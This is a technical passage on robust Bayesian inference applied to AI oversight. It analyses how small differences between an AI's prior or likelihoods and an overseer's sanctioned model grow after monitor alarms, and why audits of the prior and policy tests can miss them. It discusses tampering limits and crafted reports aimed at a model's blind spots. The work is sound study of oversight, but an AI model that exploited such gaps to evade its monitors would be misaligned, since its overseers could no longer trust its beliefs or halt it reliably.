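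Bailie and Gong (2024), in *General Inferential Limits Under Differential and Pufferfish Privacy*, make the likeness exact by restating the requirement as an interval of measures. They measure the distance between two distributions as the largest absolute log ratio of the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. The density-ratio metric, here the logarithm of k, is always between one and two times that distance. They explain that privacy researchers prefer ratios to TV because they want the published results to stay nearly indistinguishable when one person's record is changed.

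The two limits apply to different parts of Bayes' rule. In data privacy, the limit applies to the likelihoods, which are the distributions over published results, so one publication can change anyone's odds about one person's record by at most a factor of e^b. A density-ratio limit on priors requires the AI and the overseer to start with similar beliefs, but it doesn't restrict how far evidence can then move the odds.

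With a ratio limit of k = 2 on the policy, the best policy in the tampering example does the task properly 82% of the time instead of 70%, and still never tampers. If the base policy tampered once in a million runs, the new policy could tamper at most about twice in a million. But the limit restrains useful behaviour just as firmly. A model that solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts could reach only about 2%, so a limit this tight would rule out most of the improvements reinforcement learning is meant to produce.

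### Drawing the two curves

Wang and colleagues recommend a procedure that Rinderknecht and co-authors published in 2011 for obtaining the lower and upper curves that replace k in the general version of the class. An expert gives a range for each of several quantiles, such as "the median is between 3 and 5", or a range for the probability that the unknown is below some value. The analyst then chooses a family of shapes for each curve, which excludes absurd priors, and a computer finds the tightest pair of curves that fits all the ranges. The size of the class is r, the area under the upper curve divided by the area under the lower. A less certain expert gives wider ranges, which make r larger.

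After the data arrive, the analyst multiplies both curves by the likelihood. If U(E) and L(E) are the areas under the new upper and lower curves over an event E, the range is

lowest = L(E) / [L(E) + U(not E)] and highest = U(E) / [U(E) + L(not E)]

The analyst needs only two ordinary Bayesian analyses, one with a prior shaped like each curve, and the ratio of the probabilities of the evidence under those two priors, and never has to search through the priors in the class.

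Wang and colleagues apply this to models that can be simulated but whose likelihood can't be calculated. They train neural networks on simulated pairs of parameters and data until the networks can approximate the posterior for any data set. This approach, called amortised inference, takes a lot of computation for training but little for each new data set. For an ecological model of population sizes, they used 100,000 simulations for each curve. They obtain the ratio of evidence probabilities by rearranging Bayes' rule so that the unknown likelihood cancels.

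A small example shows how the two-curve version responds to surprising data. The data are five counts (0, 0, 0, 0 and 5), and the model is a Poisson distribution, whose mean and variance are the same unknown number. The curves start with an r of 3. They are closest when the unknown number is near 1.3, where the upper curve is about 1.4 times the lower, but at 5 the upper is roughly 90,000 times the lower. The sample mean is 1, where the curves are close, so an analysis based on the mean reduces r to about 2. The sample variance is 5, and when Wang and colleagues used only the variance, the posterior curves were much further apart, as they should be when data and prior disagree. However, diagnostic plots suggested that one of the network's approximations was unreliable in that analysis.

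Their largest example uses location data for 66 toads over 63 days. The model has three parameters for how far toads move overnight and how often they return to an old refuge, and the analysis reduces the data to 24 summary statistics. The team ran three versions, each with an r of 3 and extra freedom in the prior for a different parameter. They also compared movements over one day with those over two. Whichever of the two curves supplied the prior, a mismatch as large as the real one had a probability below 0.001. The model of toad behaviour was therefore wrong, no choice of prior could fix it, and a limit on k would not have revealed the problem.

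Eliciting the curves remains difficult when there are many parameters. One can draw a pair for each parameter and multiply the pairs together, but the resulting bounds soon become too loose. Ten parameters with a k of 2 each give a joint k of 1,024.

### Tails and negligible hypotheses

The main drawback of a single k is that it requires the AI to agree closely with the sanctioned prior about every hypothesis, including those that hardly matter. If k is 2, an AI that assigns a probability of three in a billion to a hazard whose sanctioned probability is one in a billion is outside the class, even though its TV from the sanctioned prior may be only 0.000000002. Few experts could defend a probability that small to within a factor of 2. If the overseer is unsure by a factor of 10 and sets k to 10, the posterior for catastrophe after one alarm ranges from 0.05 to 0.84, and that range is too wide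 to guide a decision about halting.

A limit on k also excludes any prior that does not cover the same hypotheses as the sanctioned one. This rules out Q, but it also rules out an AI that has thought of a hazard the overseer missed, which a contamination limit does not. An overseer who prefers to limit k could include a catch-all hypothesis in the sanctioned prior, such as "some other disaster", and merge any new hazards into that hypothesis before comparing the two priors.

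Continuous priors raise a more awkward problem, because k can be infinite even when the two priors are almost identical. Suppose the sanctioned prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the AI's prior is the same curve with mean 0.01. TV is 0.004, KL is 0.00005 nats and W1 is 0.01. But the ratio of the two curves at a value x is exp(0.01x − 0.00005), which grows without limit as x increases, so k is infinite. Changing the width also makes k infinite, so for any finite k the class contains no bell curve except the sanctioned one.

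An overseer could cut off the scale at five standard deviations on either side. A shift of 0.01 then gives a k of only 1.11, but a shift of 0.1 gives 2.7. Alternatively, the overseer could use two curves of different widths. Wang and colleagues give the condition for one bell curve to lie entirely below another. Under that condition, a lower curve with variance 0.8 and an upper curve with variance 1.2 allow a shift of 0.1 if r is at least 1.29. Using two curves is a reasonable compromise for ordinary quantities. It is less attractive for rare hazards, because the allowed ratio between the curves rises from 1.05 at the centre to about 190 at five standard deviations, and the overseer may care most about extreme values.

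Statisticians have another complaint, which follows from the class's main advantage. Walter (2014), in *Density Ratio Class Models and Imprecision*, notes that no amount of data will make the imprecision in the prior disappear. If an overseer and an AI measure a length together, with k at 2, the AI's probability that the true length is above the sanctioned posterior's median can be anything from one third to two thirds, whether they take ten measurements or a million. The practical disagreement still shrinks, because after a million measurements both know the length very accurately and differ only about the last decimal places.

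Walter describes two ways to narrow the range as data accumulate. Pericchi and Walley let a bell-shaped lower curve touch a flat upper curve at one value, and the range then narrows if the data centre on that value. Coolen reduces the ratio between the curves by a set amount as the sample grows, which violates the rule that every prior in the class must update by Bayes' rule. A statistician might accept this violation to get a more useful report. But the method would not work as a limit on an AI, because an AI that started within the limit and learned correctly from every observation would eventually exceed it.

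## How much a small difference in priors grows with evidence

However much data the AI and the overseer both update on, a bound on k still holds, but TV, KL, W1 and ε can all grow. An AI acts on its posterior, so a limit on its prior is useful only if it also limits the posterior. Statisticians have proved results that seem to conflict: two reasoners who keep seeing the same data will end up agreeing from almost any starting priors, yet a tiny difference between priors can become a large one between posteriors.

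### When evidence brings priors together

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) gives a reassuring example in which evidence brings different priors into agreement. A bag holds 102 coins, of which 101 are fair and one always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair one is about 0.91. Someone who wrongly thought the bag held a million coins, with one unfair, would put the probability at about 0.001. After thirty heads in a row, both probabilities are above 0.999.

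Under the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, the posterior narrows to a bell curve around the true value as data accumulate, for any prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of every possible value. Statisticians call this condition on the prior Cromwell's rule. The theorem also requires the model to include the truth and to have a finite number of unknown quantities.

If the model leaves out the truth, the posterior usually settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence. Owhadi and colleagues give the example of fitting a bell curve to data with much heavier tails. The analyst learns the right mean and standard deviation but may understate the probability of a value six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of 14 million. They concede that such an extreme mismatch would be obvious in the data, though a milder one might not be. An AI and an overseer who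 shared such a model would come to agree, but both would be wrong about rare disasters.

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that compares two reasoners with each other instead of with the truth. Each reasoner has a probability distribution over an endless stream of observations. The theorem requires absolute continuity, which means that the first reasoner gives positive probability to every event that the second does. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that the second reasoner can then be certain that their two forecasts of the entire remaining future will merge in total variation. If the condition holds in both directions, both can be certain of this. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the condition as being "not too opinionated".

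The hypothetical AI Q, which gives the catastrophe zero probability, meets this condition in only one direction. The sanctioned prior covers everything Q believes possible, so Q is certain that the overseer will come to agree with it. The overseer gives that outcome a probability of only 0.999, because if the action is catastrophic, Q can never learn that it is. R, which doubled the catastrophe's probability, meets the condition in both directions. The table shows each AI's TV from the overseer if the action is catastrophic and the better monitor keeps raising alarms, assuming the alarms are independent given the true hypothesis.

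| Alarms so far | TV between Q and the overseer | TV between R and the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.346 | 0.168 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 |

After two alarms, the overseer assigns a probability of 99% to a third, while Q assigns 1%. Q becomes increasingly confident that the action is only mildly harmful, since that is the best explanation it has left. R's beliefs eventually merge with the overseer's, but the gap between them first grows 168-fold. The theorems don't bound how long agreement takes, and the decision whether to halt comes right after the first alarm, when R's gap is widest.

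### The rate of amplification

Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, treat Bayes' rule as a function that turns a prior into a posterior, with the data held fixed, and calculate its derivative. This is the amount by which the posterior moves in TV for each unit that the prior moves, when the change in the prior is very small. They prove that

amplification ≤ largest likelihood / Z

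where the largest likelihood is the one under the hypothesis that best fits the data. The ceiling is exact for continuous priors, and for any prior that gives the best-fitting hypothesis a probability of zero.

For an alarm from the better monitor, the largest likelihood is 1 and Z is 0.00289, so the ceiling is 346. Deleting the catastrophe hypothesis moves the prior by 0.001 and the posterior by 0.346, an average amplification of 346. The amplification rises from about 226 for the first small amount of probability the AI removes to about 529 for the last, because Z falls as the AI removes the hypothesis that best explains the alarm.

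Only the ratio of the largest likelihood to Z matters here. Any particular record of a thousand coin flips has a minute probability, but that alone does not make the posterior sensitive. The ratio grows when the data conflict with the prior, and it also grows when the data are precise. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, give an example that separates these two effects. An analyst takes n measurements, each with error variance 1, of a quantity whose prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If the measurements average x̄, then

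amplification = √(n + 1) × exp( n x̄² / (2(n + 1)) )

| Number of measurements | Average of 0 (as expected) | Average of 3 (surprising) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 13 |
| 100 | 10 | 865 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 9,000 |

The values in the first column of results grow even though nothing surprising has happened. After 10,000 measurements, the posterior covers a very narrow range of values, and a small change to the prior within that range can have a large effect.

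Gustafson and Wasserman find that the amplification grows in proportion to n^(m/2), where n is the amount of data and m is the number of unknown quantities. A hundredfold increase in data therefore multiplies the amplification by 10 if there is one unknown and by 10 billion if there are ten. They call this "counterintuitive", since more data should make the prior matter less, and conclude that the derivative is unsuitable as a measure of robustness.

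Gustafson and Wasserman prove that the growth rate is the same even if every allowed prior lies in a small density-ratio class around the original, so the growth does not depend on absurd priors that put a spike exactly at the value the data indicate. This may seem to contradict the previous section, where a bound on k held no matter how much evidence arrived.

Suppose k is 2 and 10,000 measurements average 0. If an AI doubles the sanctioned density within 0.01 of zero, its TV from the overseer is 0.008 before the measurements and 0.129 after them. The gap grows sixteenfold but stays below 0.17, the ceiling on TV for that k. Doubling the density in a narrower band would bring the growth factor closer to 100 but make both gaps smaller. A bound on k therefore limits the size of the posterior gap, but not its ratio to the prior gap.

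Sensitivity does fall with more data if the priors can differ only in simple ways. When Gustafson and Wasserman allowed only bell curves with the same variance as the original, sensitivity shrank in proportion to 1/√n. When they allowed all bell curves, using geometric contamination and a family of divergences that includes KL, it shrank in proportion to 1/n. In the second case, sensitivity falls from 0.17 after 5 measurements to 0.01 after 100 if the data average 0, and from 3.8 to 0.31 if they average 4. Gustafson (1996), in *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations*, adds that the more unknown quantities there are, the narrower the class of changes must be for sensitivity to keep falling this way. An overseer could rely on these results if designers wrote the AI's prior as a bell curve, but a prior learned in training could differ from the sanctioned one in any way.

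### Sprungk's bounds

Derivatives describe very small changes, but an overseer needs a guarantee for every prior within a stated radius. Sprungk proves bounds for TV, KL and W1, all for likelihoods no greater than 1. The bound for TV extends the 2ε/Z guarantee for contamination classes to any pair of priors:

TV between posteriors ≤ (2/Z) × TV between priors

For Q after one alarm, the bound is 0.692, twice the true figure of 0.346. An overseer can also work backward from the bound to choose a radius. A TV radius of 0.00007 is enough to keep the AI's posterior within 0.05 of the sanctioned one after an alarm from the better monitor.

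For KL, the two priors must cover the same hypotheses. Write Z′ for the probability that the AI's own prior gave the data. Then

KL between posteriors ≤ [KL(A‖S) + KL(S‖A)] / (the smaller of Z and Z′)

The bound does not apply to Q. For R, the bound after one alarm is 0.24 nats, while KL(sanctioned‖AI) rises from 0.0003 to 0.057 nats.

An overseer who has not seen the AI's prior does not know Z′. Sprungk shows that Z′ is at least Z − √(2r) if KL(sanctioned‖AI) is at most r. This bound is useful only if r is below Z²/2, because otherwise it does not rule out Z′ being zero. In the example, the threshold is about 0.000004 nats, and a KL below that would keep the AI's probability of catastrophe within about 9% of the sanctioned figure.

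The threshold comes from the method of proof, and the posterior does not suddenly become unstable beyond it. At the earlier radius of 0.0002 nats, about fifty times the threshold, direct calculation shows that the posterior for catastrophe still stays between about 0.21 and 0.48. But direct calculation is easy here only because there are three hypotheses. In a large model, the overseer may have only a general bound.

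The W1 bound needs a harm scale of limited length D and a likelihood that changes by at most some amount ℓ per unit of distance. If M is the smallest average distance from the sanctioned prior to any single hypothesis, then

W1 between posteriors ≤ [(1 + Dℓ)/Z′] × (1 + ℓM/Z) × W1 between priors

In the example, D is 100, ℓ is 0.01 and M is 0.199. Q starts at a W1 distance of 0.1 from the overseer and is 34.4 units of harm away after one alarm. The bound allows a distance of up to 179, which is useless because the scale is only 100 units long.

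Sprungk considers the limit on length mild, since an analyst can always cap the distance between hypotheses, and sees the condition on the likelihood as the real restriction. For a likelihood that is merely continuous, he still proves that posteriors converge when priors converge in W1. But that result gives no rate, so an overseer can't use it to choose a radius.

Errors in the likelihood grow in the same way. Sprungk bounds the TV distance between posteriors by the prior-weighted average error in the log-likelihood divided by Z, where the weights come from the sanctioned prior. If the AI thinks the monitor catches 90% of catastrophic actions when it catches all of them, the average error is about 0.0001 and the bound is 0.036, compared with a true shift of 0.023. This result depends on measuring the error at the data actually observed. Other ways of measuring it allow brittleness, where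 a small error can shift the posterior a lot.

### How merging and amplification fit together

Sprungk's bounds weaken as data accumulate, even though the prior's influence disappears under the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. He explains that a very small change to a prior can remove the true value from its support, the range of values to which it assigns probability. The theorem then no longer applies to the altered prior, and the two posteriors concentrate around different values.

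Suppose an overseer's prior for a failure rate is uniform from 0 to 1, and the true rate is 0.3. The AI's prior is the same except that it rules out every value within 0.0005 of 0.3. The TV between the priors is 0.001. With enough data, the overseer's posterior concentrates at 0.3 and the AI's at the edges of the gap, so the TV between the posteriors approaches 1. Narrowing the gap can make the initial TV arbitrarily small, but the TV still approaches 1 with enough data.

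Sprungk gives a similar argument for W1. This time the AI moves all the probability from within 0.0005 of the truth to one edge of that interval. The W1 distance between the priors is 0.0000005. As evidence accumulates, the distance between the posteriors approaches 0.0005, which is a thousand times larger.

However, for most purposes, a failure rate of 0.3005 is as good as 0.3. The growth factor is enormous in both versions, but here the AI's final belief is almost correct, which W1 reflects and TV does not. The catastrophe has no close neighbour, so an AI that deletes it has to settle on a hypothesis 99 units of harm away, and both measures of error are then large.

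In models with infinitely many unknown quantities, the posterior may not converge on the truth even if the truth is in the prior's support. Diaconis and Freedman describe a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, but its posterior settles on a different distribution. Critics replied that no one would use such an artificial prior, so Diaconis and Freedman gave an example with priors that practising Bayesians had recommended.

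The task was to find the centre of a set of measurements whose errors have an unknown but symmetric distribution. For some error distributions with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate keeps moving between two wrong values, one on each side of the centre, even though a simple average would find the centre. Diaconis and Freedman conclude that in problems with many unknowns "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

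They also found that small changes can repair a bad prior. For example, when the data are whole numbers, every prior has others arbitrarily close to it whose posteriors converge to the truth, although "close" here has a weaker sense than TV. An overseer who requires an AI to stay extremely close to a flawed sanctioned prior might therefore exclude a better one.

### Surprising evidence

A limit on the prior works much better on average than it does after an alarm. Under the sanctioned prior, the better monitor stays silent 99.7% of the time. The gap between Q and the overseer starts at 0.001, then shrinks to about 0.0001 if the monitor stays silent or grows to 0.346 if it raises an alarm. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the average gap is 0.0011, barely more than the initial 0.001.

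This average can never exceed twice the TV between the priors. For any observation, Z times the TV between posteriors is at most

Σ |a(h) − s(h)| × likelihood(h)

If we add this up over every possible observation, the likelihoods for each hypothesis sum to 1, which leaves Σ |a(h) − s(h)|, or twice the TV between the priors. So if the sanctioned prior predicts observations well, a small prior gap will usually stay small. It can become large only when the AI sees something that was unlikely under the sanctioned prior, which is also when the overseer most needs the AI's beliefs to be sound.

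Improving the monitor makes this problem worse. With the old monitor, which raised ten times as many false alarms, deleting the catastrophe moved the posterior by only 0.045. The new monitor provides stronger evidence of catastrophe, so the posterior of an AI that cannot respond to that evidence ends up further from the overseer's. A TV radius that was adequate for the old monitor may therefore be too large for the new one.

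Limits on policies have a related weakness, although they don't involve updating beliefs. If designers limit a policy's average KL from a base policy to 0.01 nats over all prompts, the policy could still differ by 10 nats on a kind of prompt that makes up one in a thousand. Dividing by the frequency of that kind of prompt has the same effect as dividing by Z.

An overseer can prepare for surprising evidence by imagining it in advance. Diaconis and Freedman recommend the "what if" method, which builds on an idea of the statistician I. J. Good. The analyst invents data, calculates the posterior and asks whether it seems reasonable. Their derivative identifies the data for which this exercise is most informative. An overseer could go through the possible reports from each monitor, calculate the amplification for each and set the radius by the largest amplification among the reports that matter.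 This is practical for a few monitors, but an AI that reads documents or watches video can receive more kinds of evidence than anyone could list.

Once the data arrive, software can also check how sensitive the results are to the prior. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2015) did this in *Robust Inference with Variational Bayes* for a model that combines trials of microcredit (small loans) in developing countries. The model's estimates of average profits and of the loans' effect barely depended on one part of the prior but were extremely sensitive to another. The approximate calculation took 45 seconds, compared with 15 minutes for one conventional run of the model. In *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, Plummer (2025) proposes a diagnostic for conflict between prior and data that is simple to compute from the output of a conventional run. If such a diagnostic showed a conflict,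 the overseer could stop relying on the prior limit and compare the AI's posterior directly with the sanctioned posterior.

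## Whether nearly identical models can reach opposite conclusions

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the AI and the overseer agree on the likelihoods. If they don't, an AI can hold exactly the sanctioned prior and still draw the opposite conclusion from the same data, even when its likelihoods differ from the overseer's by an arbitrarily small total variation distance. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018) prove this in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* and call the effect brittleness.

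### What the theorems change

A model consists of a prior and the distribution of data that each hypothesis predicts. The first theorem keeps the prior fixed and allows each predicted distribution to change by up to r in total variation (TV) distance. The result also holds for Prokhorov distance, under which two distributions are within r if we can turn one into the other while moving at most r of the probability further than r.

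Each measurement has a precision of δ, so the analyst learns only that the true value lies within δ of the recorded one. The result assumes that, under every hypothesis, the probability of so narrow a range shrinks to zero as δ does. Owhadi and colleagues describe this as an extremely weak condition that most standard models meet. If it holds, then however small r is, once δ is small enough the possible posterior estimates of a quantity cover every value the prior allowed for it. How small δ must be doesn't depend on the number of measurements, so collecting more of them does not help.

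The second theorem concerns an analyst who has specified only part of a prior. Suppose measurements fall between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants to estimate the mean of their unknown distribution. The analyst states exact prior beliefs about k of the distribution's moments (the mean, the average square, the average cube and so on) and leaves the rest unspecified. The many priors consistent with those beliefs may all give an estimate of one half before any data, but with data measured finely enough, their estimates range from 0 to 1, however large k is.

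Owhadi and Scovel (2018), in *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas*, calculate how fine the data must be. For a single measurement and a uniform prior over the possible moments, they prove that

highest posterior estimate ≥ 1 − 4e × (2kδ/e)^(1/(2k + 1))

where e is about 2.718. The table shows the precision at which this formula guarantees that some prior in the class gives an estimate of at least 0.9.

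| Moments specified | Precision δ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.00000000004 |
| 10 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |

No instrument comes close to the precision of the last figure. But the formula is only a sufficient condition, and Owhadi and Scovel add that brittleness is easier to produce with several measurements than with one, so coarser data may be enough to cause it. Still, Owhadi and colleagues accept that at a fixed precision, brittleness seems to go away once the analyst specifies enough moments. An overseer who has written down a detailed prior should therefore worry more about the first theorem.

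### Two models that differ by a thin gap

Owhadi and colleagues illustrate the first theorem with two models of a measurement between 0 and 1. Model a has one parameter, θ, also between 0 and 1, and gives the measurement x a density of

f(x) = (1 − θ)(1 + 1/θ)(1 − x)^(1/θ) + θ(1 + 1/(1 − θ)) x^(1/(1 − θ))

Most measurements fall near 0 when θ is near 0, and near 1 when θ is near 1. The prior on θ is uniform, and the analyst again wants the mean of the measurements.

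The only measurement turns out to be 0.5. Model b is the same as model a except in a thin gap around 0.5, where it multiplies the density by one billionth for every θ below 0.999. (A slight rescaling elsewhere makes the probabilities sum to one.) For θ of 0.999 or more, the two models are identical. If the measurement is precise enough to place the value inside the gap, the calculation gives these results:

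| | Model a | Model b |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated mean before the measurement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that θ is at least 0.999, before | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Probability that θ is at least 0.999, after | 0.000001 | 0.999 |
| Estimated mean after the measurement | 0.5 | 0.998 |

A θ near 1 predicts measurements near 1, so a measurement of 0.5 is poor evidence for it. But model b makes that measurement almost impossible under every other θ, so its estimate is still close to 1. A mirror-image model, which makes the measurement almost impossible under all but the smallest values of θ, gives an estimate close to 0.

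For any θ, the total variation distance (TV) between the two models' predictions is at most three quarters of the width of the gap. If the gap is a millionth wide, the TV is below one in a million. KL divergence is no better at detecting the difference, since KL(a‖b) is at most about 15 times the width, or 0.000015 nats. A bound on the density ratio would exclude model b, because the two densities differ by a factor of a billion inside the gap.

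### Models built after seeing the data

Model b looks rigged because its gap sits exactly where the measurement fell. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst case in a Bayesian sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, so anyone who rejects model b for this reason must reject robust Bayesian analysis too. They also think it is circular to object only to "too much" dependence on the data, because the degree of dependence determines the degree of brittleness.

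That is a fair answer for a statistician who reports a range. An overseer's position is different if the AI settled on its likelihoods before the data arrived. Suppose those likelihoods are within a TV of r of the overseer's for every hypothesis, and the data follow the overseer's model. Then, after one measurement, the TV between the two posteriors is at most 2r on average, by the same argument that limited the average effect of a change in the prior. For models a and b, this bound is 0.0000015. An AI with a gap in an arbitrary place will almost never receive a measurement that falls into it. The worst case matters more if something could cause the data to fall into the gap, such as an outsider who knows where the gap is and supplies a matching report.

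The average also offers less protection as data accumulate, because its ceiling rises to 2nr with n independent measurements. Owhadi and colleagues show that averaging over the data can fail completely in the long run when the true distribution lies outside the model. Suppose the overseer's prior allows a failure rate of 1% or 2%, and the true rate is 3%. The AI has the same prior, except that it gives one millionth of its probability to 3%. After about 6,200 trials the AI typically thinks 3% as likely as 2%, and after 10,000 it is almost certain of 3%, while the overseer is almost certain of 2%. The TV between their priors was only one in a million, and the AI reached the correct rate because its prior strayed from the sanctioned one.

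### Learning and robustness

A second objection is that model b fits the data very poorly. It gave the measurement a probability about 840,000 times lower than model a did, so Ho's recommended comparison of evidence probabilities would expose it. Owhadi and colleagues reply that such models are not isolated cases, and that a model can go wrong in more directions as data accumulate. To support this, they ask what happens if every distribution in the model has to give the data a reasonable probability.

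In their example, the analyst wants the probability that a measurement is at least 3/4, and the only fixed feature of the prior is that the expected mean is 3/8. Before any data, the estimate can be at most 0.5. One prior that reaches this limit gives even odds to two distributions, one with everything at 3/4 and one with everything at 0. Now suppose every distribution in the model gives the observed data a probability within a factor α of some reference value. As the precision of the data improves, the highest posterior estimate approaches

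1 / (1 + 1/α²)

The formula follows from the odds. Compared with its probability under the reference, the data can be α times as probable under the first kind of distribution and 1/α times as probable under the second. This turns even odds into odds of α² to 1.

| α | Highest posterior estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.99 |

When α is 1, the data are equally probable under every distribution, so no prior in the class can lead to a surprising conclusion, but nothing can be learned from the data. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness are "antagonistic properties". If the tolerance applies to each measurement separately, the problem gets worse with more data. With a tolerance of 1%, the highest estimate is 0.55 after 10 measurements, 0.88 after 100 and above 0.9999 after 500.

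Some of this movement is expected, because evidence should change beliefs. An overseer who knew the likelihoods exactly would welcome data that could shift the odds a hundredfold. Such data becomes a problem when the overseer knows only that the likelihoods lie within a wide range, because the same data could then support either conclusion.

### Coarse and detailed reports

Owhadi and colleagues agree that Bayesian inference is robust when the data can take only finitely many values, as with coin flips. This is only limited reassurance, because a continuous scale divided finely enough behaves much like the undivided one.

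The better monitor from the earlier sections, which reports either alarm or silence, shows why. After an alarm, the sanctioned posterior for catastrophe is 0.346. Suppose a new version attaches one of 10,000 code numbers to each alarm. Under the overseer's model, the numbers are all equally likely and carry no information. The AI holds the sanctioned prior, but its predictions under each hypothesis may differ from the overseer's by a small TV distance.

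| Largest TV for each hypothesis | Posterior for catastrophe, alarm only | Posterior for catastrophe, alarm with a code number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 to 0.53 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.33 to 0.36 | 0 to 1 |

Tightening the limit narrows the range when there are only two possible reports. When the reports are code numbers, each number has a probability of only 0.0001 in a catastrophe. An AI can treat one of them as impossible in a catastrophe at a TV of 0.0001, and its posterior for catastrophe after seeing that number is then zero. The range becomes narrow only when the limit is far below the probability of a single report. For an AI that reads whole documents, that probability is so small that no realistic TV limit would narrow the range.

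### Measuring closeness at the data observed

In computer simulations of fluids and waves, errors can grow without limit unless the time step is short enough for the grid, a requirement engineers call a stability condition. Owhadi and colleagues ask whether Bayesian inference lacks a similar condition. They doubt that closeness in KL divergence could serve as one, since no one can verify that closeness from discrete data, and the divergence is infinite for many pairs of priors over functions.

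Sprungk traces brittleness to the way the theorems measure closeness, and his analysis suggests a candidate for the missing condition. For each hypothesis, TV adds up the differences between two predictions over all the data that might have occurred. The posterior depends only on the data that did occur. His starting point is the inequality

TV between posteriors ≤ (difference within the observed range) / Z

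where the numerator is the gap between the two predicted densities, added up over the range that contains the measurement and averaged over the prior. A TV limit allows the whole permitted difference to sit inside that range. As the measurement becomes more precise, the range narrows and Z shrinks towards zero, but the numerator need not shrink with it, so the bound grows without limit.

If the overseer instead limits the prior-averaged difference in density at every possible data value, the numerator is at most this limit times the width of the range. The numerator then shrinks as fast as Z does, so the bound stays finite. This gives the same kind of stability as Sprungk's theorems for priors, which also take the observed data as fixed.

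Under this stricter measure, models a and b are far apart. At 0.5 their densities differ by about 0.42 on average, however thin the gap is. Z under model a is also about 0.42 times the width of the range, so the bound on TV is 1, the largest possible value, and the true TV is almost 1. The practical drawback of the stricter measure is that it requires the AI's likelihoods to be accurate for every observation, including those that almost never occur.

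Abandoning Bayes' rule would not avoid the problem. Owhadi and Scovel point out that statisticians had already found similar instabilities in other estimation methods, apparently from the same cause.

### Dilation

Brittleness is an extreme form of dilation, in which either result of an observation widens the range of probabilities, as in the earlier example of two coin flips. Dilation can also distort an overseer's decisions. Suppose an overseer is sure that the probability of catastrophe is 0.001 and that an indicator light comes on half the time, but has no idea whether the two are related. Whether the light comes on or stays off, the probability of catastrophe could be anything from 0 to 0.002.

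Wasserman and Seidenfeld note that dilation conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result, from Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good, that free information is worth having before a decision. An overseer who halts the AI whenever the highest possible probability exceeds 0.0015 would let it continue before looking at the light but halt it after looking, whatever the light showed, and so might prefer not to look.

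Dilation can occur only if the set of priors allows some dependence between the experiment and the event, and an overseer can often prevent it by finding out how a monitor works before relying on it. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in certain robust Bayesian models dilation persists even in the limit of large samples, and derives its rate. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen question the contrast researchers have often drawn between dilation and the theorems on merging opinions. The theorems concern the total variation distance between whole distributions, whereas dilation concerns the range of probabilities for one event, so the two are not direct opposites.

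### Coarsened posteriors

If small errors in the likelihoods do harm because the analyst takes the data too literally, one remedy is to take them less literally. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, assume that the real data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that fit the model. Instead of conditioning on the exact data, they condition on the ideal data having been close to the real data. When they measure closeness by KL and are unsure of the amount of corruption, the result is approximately Bayes' rule with a weakened likelihood:

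coarsened posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^(1/(1 + n/m))

Here n is the number of observations, and 1/m is the expected size of the corruption in nats. The n observations count as n/(1 + n/m) observations, which never exceeds m.

Their simplest example tests whether a coin is fair. The prior gives even odds to "exactly fair" and "biased by some unknown amount". The coin is in fact fair, but errors in recording make it appear to land heads 51% of the time. To tolerate errors of about two percentage points, Miller and Dunson set m to 1,250. Their formulas give these probabilities that the coin is fair:

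| Flips | Ordinary posterior, 51% heads | Coarsened posterior, 51% heads | Coarsened posterior, 56% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.009 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.96 | 0.004 |

The recording errors eventually lead the ordinary posterior to favor a biased coin. The coarsened posterior avoids this mistake but still detects a discrepancy too large for those errors to explain. Coarsening also helps analysts count groups in data. In a simulation with two groups whose shapes differed slightly from the model's, the ordinary posterior favored more and more groups as the sample grew, while the coarsened posterior settled on two.

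However, a coarsened posterior never becomes fully certain. If an AI applied the formula with m at 1 to alarms from the better monitor, it would assign catastrophe a probability of 0.025 after one alarm, instead of 0.346. That probability would never rise above 0.346, however many alarms followed. A larger m lets the AI learn more but gives less protection.

This form of coarsening also barely reduces the effect of a thin gap. With m at 1,250 and one measurement, the exponent is 0.9992, so model b still gives an estimate close to 1. Rounding works better. If the analyst records only that the measurement was within 0.01 of 0.5, a gap a millionth wide hardly affects the probability of that report, and the two models again give nearly the same estimate. Owhadi and colleagues likewise suggest using coarser models and a fixed resolution, though this gives up some ability to converge on the exact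 truth.

### What an audit of the prior misses

An AI that reasons with model b has the same prior as one that reasons with model a, so all five measures of distance between their priors are zero. Tests of the AI's policy would probably miss the difference too, since the two systems would respond alike to almost every measurement. Owhadi and colleagues mention posterior predictive checks, in which an analyst simulates data from a fitted model and compares them with the real data. These checks can reveal a broad misfit, but a gap a millionth wide would be almost undetectable in a simulated sample of ordinary size.

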